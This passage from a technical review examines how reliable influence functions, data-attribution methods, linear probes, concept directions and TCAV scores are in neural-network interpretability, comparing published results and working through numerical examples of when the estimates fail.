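Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. The smallest network classified iris flowers into three species and had one hidden layer of five units, so they could compute its Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between the estimates and the effects of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse. They used damping to make it invertible, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

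They then trained image networks with weight decay on handwritten digits. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and checked the 40 training images with the highest scores. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for LeNet, which has 44,000, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For a test image with median loss, LeNet's correlation was 0.29. Weight decay didn't always help. On small colour photographs, ResNet-18's correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

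On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were themselves unreliable. Two more passes through the training set, with no images removed, lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.68. Basu and colleagues note that such changes can be larger than the effect of removing one image, so they suggest testing groups of images at this scale.

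Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. However, they computed scores for and retrained only the last layer. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting the last layer is a form of logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so depth had less opportunity to make the scores inaccurate. On the larger image data sets, they found that the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

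Their criticism of the testing procedure is more convincing. In two of their networks, the estimates had the same rank correlation with retraining, about 0.85, but in one they followed the real changes in loss apart from scale, while in the other they were far off. They also doubted the common shortcut of retraining from the already trained parameters instead of from scratch, which Basu and colleagues used. When they tried the shortcut on handwritten digits, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had defended the shortcut because, in their own check, retraining from scratch gave similar parameters and correlations. A low correlation in such tests may therefore come from a bad estimate, a bad measurement of the real effect, or both.

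### The question that damped scores answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain much of the disagreement. They begin with retraining from scratch and alter the procedure step by step until it matches what the damped formula computes. Each step accounts for part of the difference:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained parameters θ̂ instead of the original initialisation.
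2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty of (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² for moving away from the trained parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap arises because most training stops early. Further training then changes the network even if nobody removes anything, so Bae and colleagues switch to an objective for which the current parameters are already optimal.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing the response to the removal with a straight line.
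5. The solver error comes from approximating the matrix inverse.

After the first three changes, the new parameters are the solution to

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j),\,f(\hat\theta,x_j)\big)\;-\;\frac1N\,\ell_i(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. Here f(θ, x_j) is the network's prediction for training input j, and D_j, a Bregman divergence, measures how far this prediction has moved from the old one. For squared error, it is simply the squared difference between the two predictions. The middle term lowers the objective when the loss on input i rises. The solution is therefore a network that fits input i less well but otherwise makes nearly the same predictions with nearly the same parameters.

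The proximity penalty alone removes the difficulty in the one-parameter example. With δ = 1, it adds about 2 to the loss at −1.012, making the nearby minimum, now at 0.990, the lowest point. The damped formula gives 0.991.

Bae and colleagues tested their account by removing single training images of handwritten digits and comparing the predicted changes in test loss with three measured ones. The table shows the correlations.

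| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments used only 20 removals per network, so the first two columns are noisy. The rank correlation corresponding to the −0.55 is 0.01, so one or two removals probably account for most of the −0.55. The last column is much more consistent, although its rank correlations are lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet.

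Bae and colleagues found the same pattern on other tasks. The first three gaps accounted for most of the difference, and for most networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Stronger damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so no level of damping makes every part small. Removing more of the training data sharply increases the linearisation error.

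They conclude that influence scores accurately measure something other than what people usually want to know. They argue that this may be enough for finding mislabelled training examples. It is not enough to support a claim such as "without these reviews, the network would not have come to encode sentiment in layer 12", because an objective that holds the network close to its current predictions rules out the possibility that training might have taken a different course.

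### Three meanings of "without this input"

An analyst therefore has to say which network without the input they mean. The table shows the options for the one-parameter example.

| Question | What stays fixed | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How does this trained model respond to a slight adjustment? | The trained parameters, as starting point and anchor | 1.012 becomes 0.990 |
| What would this training run have produced without the input? | The initialisation and the order of the data | 1.012 becomes 0.987 for a start at 0.5, or −1.012 for a start at 0.01 |
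| What does training without the input produce on average? | Only the training procedure | The average changes from 0.032 to −0.032 |

The last row assumes that starting points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 98% of runs, the removal shifts the result by about 0.025. The other 2% switch sides and move by about 2, which accounts for more than half of the change in the average. Averaging the influence formula over many runs gives a change of −0.025 instead of the real −0.065, because the formula misses the switch in every run where it happens.

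Researchers often confuse repeating one run with averaging over many, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training. The difference matters because data used later in training have more influence on the network. A document that came last in one run may have a large effect on that network but an ordinary effect on average across runs.

The average across training runs can hide an influential input. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks and ask how removing an input changes the whole distribution. In an artificial regression task, removing one input shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. An input of the second kind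 could determine whether an interpretability finding appears in nearly every training run or only in some.

Checking scores by retraining also takes many runs because results vary between random seeds. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores are also inconsistent between seeds and proposes defining an input's influence with a statistical test comparing the distributions with and without it. Suppose the accuracy gap between two layers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and removing a document changes the gap by 0.2 points. An analyst would need about 48 independent runs with the document and 48 without it for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

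Pairing the training runs can reduce the number needed. In an experiment with GPT2-small in *LoRIF* (2026), the runs with and without an example used the same initialisation and the same order and grouping of the data. Even so, testing 50 examples with 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs.

### Differentiating through a training run

The score for one particular run can be computed without inverting a Hessian. If the analyst fixes the initialisation, the order of the data and all other randomness, the final network depends only on the input weights. Consider gradient descent with step size η, where B_t is the batch of inputs that the network processes at step t:

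$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{j\in B_t} w_j\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t).$$

Let r_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to the weight w_i. It starts at zero and follows

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta H_t r_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\,\mathbb{1}[i\in B_t],$$

where H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss and the last term applies only when input i is in the batch. Each time the network processes the input, it adds something to r. The curvature at later steps then shrinks or enlarges what has accumulated. This is called unrolled differentiation, and it requires neither a unique minimum nor finished training.

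If training continues for long enough at a single minimum, r converges to the classical formula, −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i. In the one-parameter example, this value is 0.2/8.30 = 0.024. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions are the limit of unrolled differentiation under certain assumptions, which do not include convexity. This may explain why the classical formula sometimes works on networks that violate its assumptions.

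Following r forwards gives the effect of one input on all the parameters, so it takes one pass for every training input. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, work backwards instead:

1. Train the network and compute the gradient of the quantity of interest φ with respect to the final state.
2. Return to the previous training step and reload its state and batch.
3. Record how much the weight of each input in the batch affects φ through that step.
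4. Carry the gradient back through the step, and repeat from step 2 until the start of training.
5. Add up the recorded amounts for each input.

One backward pass gives the exact derivative of φ with respect to every weight. The algorithm recomputes some intermediate states to avoid storing them all. In practice, a pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, or 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a small image network. Each additional quantity like φ requires another pass, so the method is better suited to checking one finding than hundreds.

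To test MAGIC's scores, Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness and compared the predicted test losses with the actual losses. When they dropped 1% of the data, the average rank correlation was 0.96 for an image network, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses correctly. The predictions became less accurate when they dropped 20% of the data.

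Part of the advantage over existing methods comes from the choice of test. The test concerned a single run, whereas TRAK, one of the two methods compared, averages over several networks and so estimates something closer to the average over seeds. Still, a correlation of 0.97 for one run is much better than any earlier published result for deep networks.

Random subsets are also easier to predict than the sets that decide a finding. A worst-case search picks an extreme set, and adding up even exact derivatives can give the wrong prediction for that set because of masking. A correct derivative can also miss a sudden jump. The one-parameter run that starts at 0.01 still ends near 1 as the input's weight falls from 1 to about 0.3, but it ends near −1 at lower weights. The derivative at weight 1 is correct but can't predict this change.

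Ilyas and Engstrom rule out such behaviour by requiring training to be smooth, so that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initialisation, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data in those steps. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests measured influence on losses. For a finding based on a probe, the analyst would also have to differentiate through the fitting of the probe, which they did not try.

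### Tests on large language models

For large language models, analysts mostly use approximations such as EK-FAC and TRAK, and it is hard to test whether they work. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) tested such scores on Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters by removing the highest-scoring texts and retraining. It noted that removing a small part of a large training set has only a marginal effect. The measured effects are therefore small for both good and bad methods. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

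Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of small effects by teaching a model facts it could not have learned elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on documents about invented functions that each return a fixed value. If N documents teach a fact, a good attribution method should give them the N highest scores when the model answers a question about that fact. Recall is the share of those N documents that receive one of the N highest scores.

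With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the question's wording reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. A plain keyword search did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss function. Language models train on the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients are related by

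$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When a model assigns a fact a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. The few tokens that state the fact then add almost nothing to the document's influence score, which comes mostly from the hundreds of other tokens. Inputs that a logistic probe classifies correctly with high confidence have low influence scores for the same reason.

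In one experiment with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents added, a simple gradient-similarity method had a recall of 0.01. Switching to log-odds raised recall to 0.35, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document then raised it to 1.00. On a separate benchmark that involves real retraining, log-odds gradients also improved all three methods that Yu and colleagues tested.

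However, their main measure, recall, tests whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. A method can do this well without predicting the effect of any removal, so recall does not show whether the original scores were wrong. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should hardly affect what the model knows, so a score close to zero may correctly estimate the effect of leaving one out.

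High scores can also mislead analysts about which property of a document matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations on pretraining data for not checking whether high-scoring examples have the property being studied. A document might score highly because it shares a different feature with the query, one that often occurs alongside that property. Until influence scores do better in evaluations on pretraining data, analysts should use them on large language models to choose which removals to test, and base the finding on the results of those tests.

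### Findings that change in jumps

Influence scores can be useless even for a probe with a convex loss and a well-behaved Hessian if the quantity of interest changes in jumps. Accuracy, ranks, membership in a top-ten list and yes-or-no statements such as "accuracy exceeds 90%" all change this way, so their derivatives are zero between jumps and undefined at them. If every input has a score of zero, a search can't use the scores to rank the inputs.

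*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows that a list of top features can change even when the weights used to rank them are fairly stable. It fitted ridge regressions with 75 weights, one per feature, on different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weight vectors from different samples had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their lists of the five features with the largest weights shared only two to four features (an overlap of 0.25 to 0.67, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists).

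When a quantity jumps, the remedy is to differentiate a smooth one that tends to move with it, such as the stand-in for accuracy from the section on worst-case removal.

| Quantity that jumps | Smooth substitute |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average probability of the correct label, or the loss on the evaluation set |
| AUROC | Average of σ((s_i − s_j)/τ) over pairs of a positive input i and a negative input j, where s is the probe's score |
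| "The score exceeds a threshold" | The score minus the threshold |
| "Layer 12 is the best layer" | The gap in loss between layer 12 and each other layer |
| Membership in a top-k list | The gap between each item on the list and each item off it |

If the score being compared with the threshold is itself an accuracy, it needs a smooth substitute first.

A list of five features out of 75 has 5 × 70 = 350 gaps between a listed feature and an unlisted one. The analyst can estimate the smallest set of inputs that closes each gap, then take the smallest of these sets. Suppose the fifth feature has a weight of 0.50 and the sixth a weight of 0.49. If removing one prompt lowers the fifth by 0.008 and raises the sixth by 0.005, the gap changes from 0.010 to −0.003 and the list changes, which the derivative of the list itself would not have predicted.

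A substitute can also move in the opposite direction from the quantity it replaces. Suppose a probe has margins of 0.1 and 1.0 on two evaluation inputs, where the margin is the probe's score with its sign chosen so that positive means correct. Both predictions are right, and the average probability of the correct label is 0.63. If removing some training inputs changes the margins to −0.1 and 3.0, the average probability rises to 0.71, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

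The re-run is therefore essential, and for some findings no smooth approximation is adequate. If many items in a ranking are almost tied, the gaps between their scores can show which swap is likely to come first, but not how much of the list will remain after 1% of the inputs are removed. A derivative also can't detect when a removal changes a discrete decision in the pipeline, such as which layer cross-validation selects. These cases require re-estimation, and if the claim is about training networks in general, that means retraining with several seeds.

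## Probe accuracy and concept directions under changed examples

Refitting a linear probe takes little compute, so analysts can directly test how a probing finding changes when the examples change. The right test depends on the claim. High accuracy on held-out inputs supports the claim that a layer's activations carry a property. Claiming that one layer carries it better than another requires comparing two probes on the same inputs. A claim that a particular vector is the property's direction is about an angle, which accuracy doesn't measure.

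### Three claims about the same probes

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report results that bear on all three claims. They had two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, and stored the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then asked each question again with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with a stored set. They labelled the stored set "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Their probes, logistic regressions with a tuned ridge penalty, predict this label.

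On held-out questions, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, and it varied little across five folds (median standard deviation 0.011). A probe could score well just by detecting how early in the reasoning a token comes, because earlier activations recover the answer more often. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and fitted new probes, which reached only 0.55 and 0.53. The label is therefore decodable on new questions from the same task, but on questions from other tasks the original probes' average AUROC fell to 0.66 and 0.63.

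The evidence about layers is more mixed. In Llama, layer 29 had a higher AUROC than layer 27 on 24 of the 25 tasks, so it would still lead on most of the remaining tasks if any 22 were removed. Layer 31 had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.836 for layer 29. This difference was statistically significant, but it is so small that it gives only weak support for calling layer 31 the best layer. In Qwen, the three layers tested did not differ significantly from one another.

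The directions were less stable than the accuracies. Each probe had five versions, one for each fold left out, and any two versions shared three quarters of their fitting data. The median cosine between a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, or an angle of 33 to 35 degrees. When the direction was instead the difference between class means, the median was 0.99 in both models.

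### High accuracy from a poorly determined direction

A probe's accuracy can be stable even when its direction isn't, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activations have d dimensions, the two classes are centred at +m and −m along one axis, and every dimension has independent noise with standard deviation 1. If the probe's direction has cosine c with the true axis, the projected class means are +mc and −mc, and the noise along the direction still has standard deviation 1. With the threshold at zero, the accuracy is Φ(mc), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

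With m = 3, a perfect direction gives 99.9% accuracy, and a direction with c = 0.8 gives 99.2%. Two probes fitted to separate samples can therefore both reach 99.2% even though the cosine between them is only about 0.8² = 0.64 (an angle of 50 degrees), because the errors in their directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

If the analyst estimates the direction by the difference between class means, with n examples per class, the difference has length 2m along the true axis and noise of variance 2/n in each dimension. The cosine between directions from two independent samples is then about

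$$c^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d}{2nm^2}}.$$

For m = 3 and d = 2,048, this gives the following values.

| Examples per class | Accuracy | Cosine between directions from two independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.0% | 0.22 |
| 200 | 99.2% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.99 |

Increasing the data from 200 to 10,000 examples per class barely changes the probe's accuracy but makes the estimated direction much more precise. A data set large enough to show that a concept is decodable may therefore be far too small to support a claim about its direction.

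Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, find the same relationship for ridge-penalised logistic probes in a theoretical model with normally distributed activations. They split the weight vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. Accuracy depends on the ratio α/σ, and the cosine between two independent fits is approximately α²/(α² + σ²). The penalty affects both, so a poorly chosen penalty can reduce accuracy and stability together.

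### Maximum-margin weights, ridge weights and class-mean differences

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted unpenalised logistic probes for 148 visual concepts in an image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every probe classified all its training images correctly. When this happens, as is common in high dimensions, no finite set of weights gives the best fit. They cite a 2018 result by Soudry and others that, under gradient descent, the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

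An example's loss shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so once the weights are large, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples nearest the boundary. Only these examples determine the final direction, so removing any of the others leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged.

Suppose a data set has 99 positive examples at (4, 0), one at (1, 2) and 100 negative examples at (−4, 0), and the probe has no intercept. The maximum-margin direction is (2, 3), which gives all 200 examples the same margin. Removing the single example at (1, 2) turns the direction by 56 degrees, to (1, 0). Accuracy is 100% before and after, and the new probe also classifies the removed example correctly. The difference between the class means turns by only about 0.1 degrees.

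A ridge penalty gives a direction between these two. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where every predicted probability is close to 0.5 and each example affects the weights roughly in proportion to its activations, regardless of its distance from the boundary. If the classes are balanced, the resulting direction is nearly that of the class-mean difference. As the penalty weakens, examples near the boundary have more influence. In the example, removing the input at (1, 2) turns the direction by about 8 degrees with λ = 1 and about 31 degrees with λ = 0.001.

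The maximum-margin solution can depend on all the examples rather than just a few. If all activations have the same length and are at right angles to each other, every example lies equally close to the boundary. With balanced classes, the maximum-margin direction then equals the class-mean difference. Sampling noise in many dimensions may still make the direction unreliable, even though no single input is decisive. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also note that Adam, a widely used training algorithm with adaptive step sizes, produces clearly different weights from ordinary gradient descent. The direction of an unpenalised probe can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the data.

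Probe weights and class-mean differences can point in different directions even with unlimited data. For example, if one activation equals the label plus noise and a second contains only that noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the class means differ only in the first activation, so their difference points along (1, 0). In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, the direction in which the activations vary with the probe's output was almost identical to the class-mean difference, but its median cosine with the probe weights was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. An analyst who calls a vector "the direction" of a property should therefore say whether it is the best direction for reading the property or the direction in which the class means differ.

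### Stability under folds, random drops and resampling

Gao and colleagues tested the choice of penalty on three language models and six data sets. For each layer, they re-estimated the direction 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples, and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. The median of this average over the 18 combinations of model and data set was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty on validation data, compared with 0.81 for a fixed penalty. Class-mean differences were more stable than either, but in a larger comparison with six models, their accuracy averaged over layers was about 7 percentage points lower than that of the tuned probes.

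Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, worked with much less data. He fitted probes for six categories from moral psychology, such as care, fairness and loyalty, to OLMo-2 1B, a small language model with 2,048 activations per layer. He trained each probe on 32 pairs, each made up of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. The probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on small held-out sets. He then drew 200 bootstrap resamples of the pairs and compared the direction from each with the original, treating a cosine of 0.80 as the threshold for a stable direction. The mean cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and mostly above 0.80 from layer 6 on.

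These cosines are high partly because the estimates share data. If the labels were random, a class-mean difference would be only noise, but two estimates from overlapping data would share some of that noise. In high dimensions, their cosine would roughly equal the fraction of examples they have in common.

A bootstrap has a similar floor. Resampling adds noise about as long as the original noise vector and at right angles to it, which turns the vector by 45 degrees and gives a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Repeated copies of an example don't affect a maximum-margin probe, and a resample of 32 pairs contains on average 64% of the distinct pairs. If the activations are at right angles to each other, the cosine is therefore √0.64 = 0.80.

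| Study | Change to the data | Cosine expected from noise alone | Probe weights | Class-mean differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Two versions share 75% of the data | about 0.75 | 0.82 and 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Gao and colleagues | Two versions share about 80% | about 0.80 | 0.81 fixed penalty, 0.90 tuned | higher than tuned probes on average |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Resample compared with the original | about 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.80 in early layers, mostly above 0.80 later | – |

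The expected values are a rough guide for probe weights, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but they suggest that a threshold of 0.80 is too low for a bootstrap of 32 pairs. The accuracies show that these probes detect something real, but the cosines are weak evidence that 32 new pairs would give the same direction. Shuffling the labels, repeating the whole test and comparing the cosines would provide a better benchmark. The cosine of 0.99 for class-mean differences is well above what shared noise can explain.

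A stable direction isn't necessarily useful for changing a model's behaviour. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the activations at the end of each prompt onto a direction averaged over all the questions in a task. Llama's mean accuracy stayed at 46%, and Qwen's fell from 52% to 50%. Using a separate direction for each question raised the accuracies to 85% and 86%. But these directions came from activations that had already produced the correct answer to the same question, so the gains don't show that one direction solves the task in general.

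### Concept examples and what they are contrasted with

A concept direction also depends on the examples that lack the concept. Reblitz-Richardson found that his six moral directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, which suggests a shared moral component. Six control directions, built the same way for unrelated properties such as tense, number and topic, averaged 0.013. When he contrasted non-moral texts with one shared set of 40 neutral statements instead of matched neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. If several directions are computed by subtracting the same neutral mean, they all contain whatever is peculiar to the neutral statements.

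His matched pairs avoid this artefact, but he acknowledges that they don't show whether the shared component represents morality or emotional charge. The angles also depend on how the directions are estimated. In the first layer, the average cosine between the moral directions was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with class-mean differences.

He then estimated the directions again from 30 independently written vignettes, five for each moral category, using the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Each new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original direction for the same category. Low values are expected with so few vignettes. All six cosines were positive, but the shared component alone could explain that. Showing that the care direction carries over would require it to have a higher cosine with the new care direction than with, say, the new fairness direction.

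Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on positive examples that did not contain the concept. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. Then they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. On real test images of the 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy could therefore come from features that occur alongside the concept, such as the background.

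The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as further evidence that ordinary probes rely on such features. This is less convincing than the accuracy result because the images for the second kind of probe were selected using the ordinary probe, so the two groups of images differed along the ordinary probe's direction from the start.

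### Why a TCAV score can vary when its vector is stable

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a concept direction. Analysts usually obtain one by separating examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random inputs. In 2018, Kim and others introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which uses the CAV to test whether the concept matters for a class, such as "zebra". For each zebra image, the analyst computes the gradient of the network's output for "zebra" with respect to the activations and takes its inner product with the CAV. This product, called the sensitivity, is positive if a small step towards "stripes" raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

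Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how much a concept activation vector (CAV) varies when an analyst keeps the concept examples but draws a new set of N random inputs. They measure this variability by summing the variances of the CAV's entries. For a difference of means, the sum is exactly proportional to 1/N. They prove that, under some technical conditions, it falls at the same rate for penalised logistic regression as N grows. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-text combinations, with N between 10 and 300, agreed with this.

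As the number of random inputs grows, the concept activation vector (CAV) converges to a limit that still depends on the particular concept images, such as those of stripes. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in a widely used image collection has only about 50 images. If those images were also sampled at random, the variance due to them would remain however many random inputs were added.

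The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling even though the CAV kept getting more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose an input's sensitivity has mean μ and standard deviation s/√N over repeated draws of the random inputs. It is positive with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{s}\right).$$

If μ is zero, this probability is one half for every N, and the input's vote has a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a yes-or-no result. If μ/s is 0.05, the probability of a positive vote is 69% with 100 random inputs, 84% with 400 and 99.4% with 2,500. Near-zero sensitivities therefore only delay the convergence. A permanent plateau requires some inputs with a mean sensitivity of exactly zero. An analyst with a few hundred random inputs may not be able to distinguish a permanent plateau from delayed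 convergence.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend stabilising the score by dividing the random inputs among several runs, fitting a separate CAV in each and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent and their size is fixed, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. To stabilise the CAV itself, they recommend using as many random inputs as possible in a single run, with the difference of means as the estimator.

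Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that splitting a fixed number of inputs makes each CAV noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. With μ/s = 0.05 and 2,500 inputs, splitting makes the result both more biased and more variable. A single run on all the inputs gives a positive vote 99.4% of the time, with a variance of 0.006, while 25 runs of 100 inputs give an expected score of 0.69, with a variance of 0.009.

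They replace each yes-or-no vote with the smooth function Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity and α controls how sharply the function rises. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half. They propose two values for α:

- α = √N/s makes the score the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal noise and no prior preference for any value.
- α = √N/(s√(r − 1)) gives the same expected score as averaging r separate runs, but with a single CAV and no larger variance.

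For several inputs, the analyst estimates the noise in each input's sensitivity separately and then averages the smooth votes.

Neither choice makes the score converge for a truly neutral input. With the probability version, the score of such an input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, for every N. With the version that matches five runs, the variance is about 0.032, compared with 0.05 for the five runs. The variance does not fall to zero in either version because α grows with √N, which offsets the shrinking noise. If α stays fixed, the variance falls to zero, but the score then depends on the size of the sensitivities and can no longer be interpreted as a probability. For borderline concepts, reporting the sensitivities and their standard errors is more informative than reporting the score alone.

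### One BERT neuron, several apparent meanings

In an early case, a pattern that looked convincing on one data set failed to carry over to another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meanings of single neurons in BERT's final layer, where a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in the activation vector. They used the common method of running many sentences through the network and reading the ten that activate the neuron most.

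Among 164,246 sentences from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they mostly described characters taking objects such as documents or business cards out of bags and pockets. An analyst with only one of these data sets could have reported a clear but wrong interpretation.

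Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated sets of top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, along with sets of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets. The result for random directions is the most damaging for the method, because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary direction to represent a concept.

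They explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of the activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other. The four data sets also occupy different regions, so each has a different cluster at its edge. They also tested whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent in sentences as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia data sets. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both, little more than the 6% expected if the patterns in the two data sets were unrelated.

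The Quora interpretation is based on ten sentences, or 0.006% of the data, but removing them might not expose the problem, because the next ten could come from the same cluster and show the same pattern. Changing the data set is more informative here, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend it for interpretability research in general.

### How many examples, and how much noise

The number of examples an analyst needs depends on which claim they want to support. For a comparison between layers, *On the data requirements of probing* starts from a small pilot study and estimates how many more examples would distinguish two probes. A standard approximation is

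$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,q}{g^2},$$

where g is the true accuracy gap and q is the share of inputs on which exactly one probe is right. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. For layers A and B from the earlier example, with a gap of one percentage point and disagreement on 7% of the inputs, n is about 5,500. But this calculation concerns only sampling variance and doesn't protect the ranking against the removal of about 1% of the inputs.

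Gao and colleagues argue that a probe's accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of examples to dimensions. They varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, data set and layer, and the accuracies followed their theoretical prediction fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. However, this figure uses the best penalty from a grid for each combination. Because the number of dimensions was fixed within each combination, the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of examples.

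An analyst can also leave the probe unchanged and perturb its input activations. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to held-out activations and recorded the noise level at which accuracy fell below 60%. The average level was 5.0 for OLMo-2 1B and 2.2 for OLMoE, a related network that sends each token through only a few of its many components. By this measure, the moral categories seemed much more fragile in OLMoE, but its activations are smaller, so the same noise disturbs them more. After he scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's activations, the levels were 10.0 and 8.2, and most of the difference disappeared. He also had to average over ten draws of the noise, because a single draw gave unstable results.

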